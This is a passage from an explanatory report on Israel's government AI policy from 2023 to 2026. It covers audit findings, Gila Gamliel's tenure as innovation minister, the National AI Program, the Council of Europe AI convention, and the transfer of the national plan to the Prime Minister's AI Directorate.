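The auditors also pointed to Israel's falling international rankings. In the Oxford index of how ready governments are for AI, Israel fell from 20th in 2022 to 30th in 2023. In the Tortoise index, it fell from fifth in 2021 to seventh in 2023 and ninth in 2024. The audit's English abstract dates the fall from fifth place to 2019–2024, but the full Hebrew report puts Israel 12th in 2019, so it still ranked higher in 2024 than in 2019.

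Israel's Tortoise ranking for government strategy, the measure closest to the ministry's own work, rose from 47th in 2023 to 32nd in 2024, even though the index had grown from 62 countries to 83. Goldschmidt had wondered whether Israel scored low in 2023 partly because it had not yet published its strategy. The later rise fits that explanation but does not prove it.

Goldschmidt's summary for the Knesset's research centre, dated 11 April 2024, about three weeks after Akunis left, compares Israel's strategy with those of six other countries. Like several of them, Israel had set few specific tasks, and much of its strategy consisted of general statements. South Korea had listed 100 tasks and the ministry responsible for each. Goldschmidt also knew of no national body in Israel for the ethics of data or AI, such as those in Germany, Britain and Singapore.

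Israel's approach to legislation was closest to that of the United States, which aimed not to hinder the market. Goldschmidt thought Israel's small number of government bodies might at least make coordination quicker, but the auditors' findings show little sign of that.

The State Comptroller praised the ministry for consulting widely on regulation and for establishing the knowledge and coordination centre. But the centre was slow to take shape. In December 2023, ten months after Resolution 173, the ministry was still writing about it in the future tense. In April 2025 the Innovation Authority was still writing that way about the centre's two forums, one for regulators and one for the public.

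Akunis had only three months to get the cabinet decision he had promised on the 2023 policy, and he left office on 18 March 2024 without it. The cabinet had still not approved the policy when the State Comptroller's auditors finished their work. The Comptroller told the Innovation and Justice ministries to update the policy and bring it to the cabinet, and to consider whether Israel needed a law like the EU's or binding rules for particular sectors.

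## Gila Gamliel: a larger program, then loss of the lead to the Prime Minister's Office

Gila Gamliel became innovation minister on 18 March 2024, after more than a year as intelligence minister. She inherited the 2023 policy, nine newly chosen government AI projects and a second phase of the TELEM programme that the cabinet had already approved. Over the next 18 months she announced additions to these. Then the cabinet created the AI Directorate, and the Prime Minister's Office became responsible for writing Israel's national AI plan.

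### Growth, rankings and risk

Gamliel set out her aims within days of taking office, at a summit run by The Jerusalem Post. She wanted to "put Israel at the forefront of research and development in Artificial Intelligence", according to Cogeril's *Israel aspires to lead in Artificial Intelligence*. She also promised to invest in science and infrastructure and to make sure AI served Israel's citizens.

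Cogeril cites a survey by Startup Snapshot in which only 42% of AI investors thought Israel had a competitive edge in the field. Startup Snapshot attributed this to limited access to large datasets, a shortage of skilled people and strong competition from the United States and China.

Soon after the State Comptroller's audit of November 2024, a report by Gamliel's ministry gave mixed findings on AI in Israel. The country had filed more AI patents per person than any other over the previous decade, and its AI papers had the highest average number of citations. But its output of AI publications had fallen by about 28%, compared with an average fall of about 7% in OECD countries, according to Hayadan's *The main challenges in artificial intelligence in Israel*.

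The ministry also reported that Israel ranked 65th out of 83 countries on part of the Tortoise index. According to Ynetnews' *New report on AI in Israel highlights strengths, challenges*, this part includes government strategy, while Hayadan limits it to regulation, legislation and public opinion. Hayadan's description fits better with the State Comptroller's finding that Israel ranked 32nd for strategy in the same index. However, Hayadan also reports that Israel ranked 62nd for national AI policy, which is hard to reconcile with the Comptroller's figure unless the two figures come from different indexes.

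Gamliel responded by calling AI "a strategic growth engine for the Israeli economy" that could add tens of billions of shekels to GDP. She said the weaknesses described in the report showed why Israel had to protect and nurture the field. She also said she had ordered "significant resource allocation" for it, but did not name a sum.

She said much less about risks from AI itself. She warned instead that Israel could fall behind and that some citizens could miss out on the benefits. She emphasized the second concern more than her predecessors had. She particularly wanted local governments to use AI, as a way of reducing disparities.

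### The second phase of the national programme

On 17 September 2024 the funders launched the second phase of the National AI Program, with NIS 500 million to spend by 2027. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) presented it as a broad expansion. It was to include:

- a national AI research institute, where Israeli and foreign academics would work with industry
- "moonshot" projects, meaning research aimed at scientific breakthroughs that industry and the military could use
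- a training programme in the army to produce hundreds of AI specialists, and incentives for experts to move to Israel
- access to government data for researchers and companies
- more AI projects in ministries and local authorities

The second phase was wider in scope than the first, but its funding was probably not new. The cabinet had approved the same amount for a second phase in Resolution 173, a year before Gamliel became minister. The programme's total of about NIS 1 billion is also too small to include a large addition.

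In an announcement she shared with the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, and the heads of the other funding bodies, Gamliel said, "We will establish a National AI Research Institute". It had still not been established twenty-one months later, in June 2026, when the cabinet approved a national programme stating that a National Artificial Intelligence Institute "will be established", according to Israel National News. In 2024 the institute was meant to be a place for advanced research, but by 2026 its main purpose was to connect government, universities, industry and investors.

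### The Council of Europe convention

Gamliel also said Israel would carry out the second phase "responsibly, in line with the international agreements we have signed". She did not name the agreements, but the most recent was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it let non-members such as Israel and the United States join the negotiations.

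This is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. A country that ratifies it must make sure that AI systems comply with human rights throughout their use, and must give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. These obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country can apply the same rules to other companies or address the risks in another way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

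The part on public authorities matters most for Israel, because the 2023 policy covered only the private sector. But the treaty's obligations apply to a signatory only after it ratifies the treaty.

Gamliel's personal role in this is unclear. Resolution 212 placed the subject within her remit, but the negotiations had begun well before she took office.

### The expert forum and the sandbox fund

Both of the forums promised in the 2022 draft moved forward under Gamliel.

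The ministry issued a public call, reported by The Jerusalem Post, for experts from universities, industry and civil society to join a forum. Members would help the government write a strategy for the safe use of AI, shape regulation that supports innovation and contribute to Israel's position in international talks. They would also advise on the risks regulators face, both in normal times and in emergencies. The ministry's knowledge and coordination centre, by then called the Government Center for AI Regulation and Policy, was to choose the members and run the forum. It is unclear what advice the experts gave or whether the government used it.

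In 2025 the ministry used a meeting of the regulators' forum, at least its second, to announce a fund for regulatory sandboxes. More than 150 officials, lawyers and people from industry took part, according to The Jerusalem Post. Ministries and regulators could propose trials in fields such as health, education and transport. The winners would get money as well as legal and technical help, and the organisations testing the technology would face fewer of the usual fines and liabilities.

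The fund had NIS 1 million, a third of what a single small project could receive under Akunis's call for government AI projects, so it could pay for little more than a few modest trials. But it gave the ministry a role in an area that Resolution 173 had assigned to the Regulatory Authority in the Prime Minister's Office. The ministry supervised the fund together with that authority, the Innovation Authority and the Finance and Justice ministries.

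Even at the launch of a regulatory tool, Gamliel spoke mostly about benefits, calling AI "a lever for improving quality of life, optimizing government services, and strengthening Israel's leadership". Her ministry's documents are more specific about risk, which suggests that the officials in the coordination centre, rather than the minister, were driving the work on regulation.

### The programme paper of 2025

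The ministry had been working on a new national plan since at least August 2024, but the next one published was the National AI Program's own paper, dated April 2025, from the Israel Innovation Authority. It describes Gamliel's ministry as one of several members of the program, alongside the other TELEM funders, the National Digital Agency and the Foreign and Justice ministries. A central management team led the program, and a scientific committee headed by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham advised it.

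The paper sets five objectives. The first three, which concern research infrastructure, the high-tech industry and the public sector, continue earlier plans. The fourth is to strengthen Israel's international position. This includes joining talks on AI rules so that Israel can influence the rules and keep its "freedom of action".

The fifth objective, the most ambitious, would require every ministry to prepare its own field for AI, including schools, hospitals, transport, employment, energy and agriculture. This went further than Akunis's competition, in which ministries applied for money to build particular tools. Neither the innovation minister nor the programme had the authority over other ministries that this objective required.

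The paper keeps to the 2023 policy on regulation. It claims "impressive achievements" in every area of the programme, which is hard to reconcile with how little of the first-phase money the funders had committed by the end of 2023. It also reports that the number of AI academics was stagnating and that limited access to computing was delaying research, two of the main problems that Orna Berry's committee had identified in 2020.

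### How the lead moved

On 21 September 2025 the Finance Ministry announced that the government was setting up a national AI council as a support unit in the Prime Minister's Office, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security*. The council became the AI Directorate, which had NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026.

Smotrich and the Prime Minister's Office made the decision, as Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025) reports. The Finance Ministry had not recognised the Innovation Ministry's plan, but it was now a sponsor of the Directorate, which would write the next one. This sponsorship gave the Directorate an advantage the Innovation Ministry had never had.

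The new unit's main tasks were to recruit skilled people, expand computing and bring AI into government systems. It also had to estimate AI's future energy needs, study its effects on jobs and promote "up-to-date policy in the areas of regulation and ethics". That last task overlaps with Resolution 212.

Netanyahu appointed Erez Askal to lead the Directorate on 12 October 2025. Askal is a retired brigadier general who once commanded Unit 9900, a military intelligence unit. The Jerusalem Post reports that he had 20 posts to fill, and that the Directorate was due to get NIS 13 million a year for salaries and running costs from 2027. The Directorate was small and had a much smaller budget than the National AI Program, but its strength was its direct link to the prime minister.

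The cabinet wanted a multi-year plan within 120 days of the September decision, or by about 19 January 2026. It missed that date by almost five months.

The cabinet unanimously approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. The plan would give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, each year from 2027 to 2032. It also included centres to develop AI applications and measures to bring Israeli researchers home.

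The full national programme followed on 16 June. Its most concrete target was 100,000 processors for AI in Israel. The cabinet also promised a national quantum computer, training for the whole population, a way to plan for changes in the labour market and work to counter deepfakes. Askal said his Directorate had drawn up the decision "jointly with all government branches". Netanyahu presented it as his own proposal. His stated goal, to make Israel a world leader, was much the same as Gamliel's in 2024.

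### Which powers the ministry kept

The ministry lost the lead on the national plan, but it is unclear what happened to its formal powers. Neither Xinhua nor Port2Port mentions an amendment to Resolution 212 or any role for Gamliel in the September decision. If the cabinet left the resolution unchanged, two bodies now have overlapping mandates.

| Area | Before September 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
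| National plan | The innovation minister was to write it | The AI Directorate wrote it |
| AI in government services | The ministry ran the competition for projects, with help from the National Digital Agency | The Directorate sets priorities and the agency carries them out |
| Regulation and ethics | The ministry led, with the Justice Ministry as its partner | The Directorate also promotes policy, but there is no sign that it took over the ministry's coordination centre |
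| International cooperation | The minister represented Israel in civilian AI forums | The Directorate seeks alliances and the ministry continues its science diplomacy |
| Data policy | The ministry led | No announced change |
| Computing | The TELEM funders, chiefly the Innovation Authority | The Directorate plans the expansion |

The ministry probably kept more of its role in regulation than in any other area. None of the eight main provisions the government published in June 2026 dealt with regulation or ethics, even though the September decision had included both among the Directorate's tasks. The Jerusalem Post expected the Directorate to help bring order to the field without rules that stifle innovation. The ministry had taken a similar position since 2022, so the move did not signal a stricter approach.

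The loss of public-sector AI was more of a setback. This had been Akunis's main programme, and Gamliel wanted to extend it to local government. Port2Port describes the digital agency, which is part of the Prime Minister's Office, as the Directorate's "executive arm" in this area. The agency had worked with the ministry on the earlier projects, so it could continue much of the work without her.

Gamliel still had a visible international role. In September 2026 she led the ministry's annual conference for foreign diplomats, where AI was a main subject. About 120 ambassadors and science attachés from some 60 missions attended, according to People and Computers' *משרד המדע הציג לשגרירים ונספחים מדעיים את מפת החדשנות של ישראל* (2026).

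Gamliel is not known to have objected publicly to the transfer. The cabinet, of which she was a member, approved the May work plan unanimously, so she cannot have voted against it. But that is weak evidence that she supported the change, since a Likud minister had little to gain from opposing Netanyahu on a project he had made his own.

### Criticism and defence

Much of the criticism under Gamliel was about execution. Or Lenchner, the head of the data company Bright Data, called the ministry's report on AI a warning sign. He told Ynetnews that Israel remained in the top ten of the Tortoise index only because of its skilled workforce, and that this workforce was eroding, with 800 high-tech workers leaving the country every month since the Gaza war began. He also blamed "a culture of embellishing reality and engineered reports".

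That last charge is unfair to this report, which included the weak results along with the strong ones. It better describes official announcements that present money the cabinet had already approved as a new step forward.

Hayadan used the same report to call for a unified strategy with timetables and performance indicators, and for a body that would bring together the science ministry, the Finance Ministry and the Privacy Protection Authority. It also called for legislation on AI in sensitive areas such as health, law and security, including rules on who is liable for what algorithms do. The AI Directorate meets the call for a central body, although it is in a different ministry from the one Hayadan had in mind. The call for legislation goes beyond anything Gamliel or the Directorate proposed.

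In her defence, Gamliel said her ministry was already investing and would continue to take steps to secure "Israel's future as an innovation powerhouse". The government could also point to problems that no innovation minister could have solved alone. The Jerusalem Post lists a shortage of space for data centres and of energy to run them, and a state that is slow to start new projects. Data centre approvals had been delayed for years. The newspaper said that cutting this red tape might be one of Askal's most useful jobs.

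These obstacles explain the slow progress on computing better than they explain the missing research institute or the tiny sandbox fund. The Directorate has not yet shown that it can do better. Its first chips are due in 2027. Globes had earlier reported on a draft national plan that called for NIS 25 billion, and it described the plan the Directorate unveiled as "modest".

### After the 2026 election

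Netanyahu planned to make AI a major theme of his election campaign. In August 2026 he promised Oren Dobronsky, a high-tech entrepreneur, a post as minister for AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu promises high-tech entrepreneur Dobronsky AI minister role*. Walla's *נתניהו הבטיח לדוברונסקי את תפקיד שר ה-AI בממשלה הבאה* (2026) reported that the promise depended on Netanyahu forming the next government. If he had carried it out, the innovation minister would probably have lost more responsibility for AI, this time to another minister.

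After the election, Gamliel backed Netanyahu's call for a broad government. She argued that neither bloc could govern alone and that Likud would not go into opposition, Kempinski (2026) reported in *Minister Gila Gamliel* on 10 November. Less than four weeks later, Gadi Eisenkot announced a government without Likud.

Gamliel was still in office on 7 December, because the Knesset had not yet voted on the new government. The vote must take place by 14 December, and Eisenkot needs only more votes for than against, according to Israelinfo's *Когда и в каком составе будет сформировано 38-е правительство Израиля*.

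Her successor was not yet known. i24NEWS's *Liran Avisar Ben-Horin poised to become Israel's first female finance minister* (2026) reported that on 6 December the innovation portfolio was one of three the coalition had yet to allocate. A day later, Israelinfo counted 14 assigned portfolios and named no innovation minister. The ministry seemed safe, since it was not among those Eisenkot was expected to abolish. Farkash-HaCohen was expected to return to government as energy minister, in charge of a field she once regulated and with a say over the power supply that data centres need.

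The coalition talks could also break up Netanyahu's 2025 arrangement. Globes reported on 2 December that the Democrats, a left-wing party in Eisenkot's bloc, wanted to move the National Digital Agency to the Communications Ministry. The party was expected to run that ministry. The Directorate would then have to work through an agency under another minister to bring AI into government services, much as the Innovation Ministry had done. The Directorate's future is also uncertain, because Eisenkot's government could replace the cabinet decisions it rests on.
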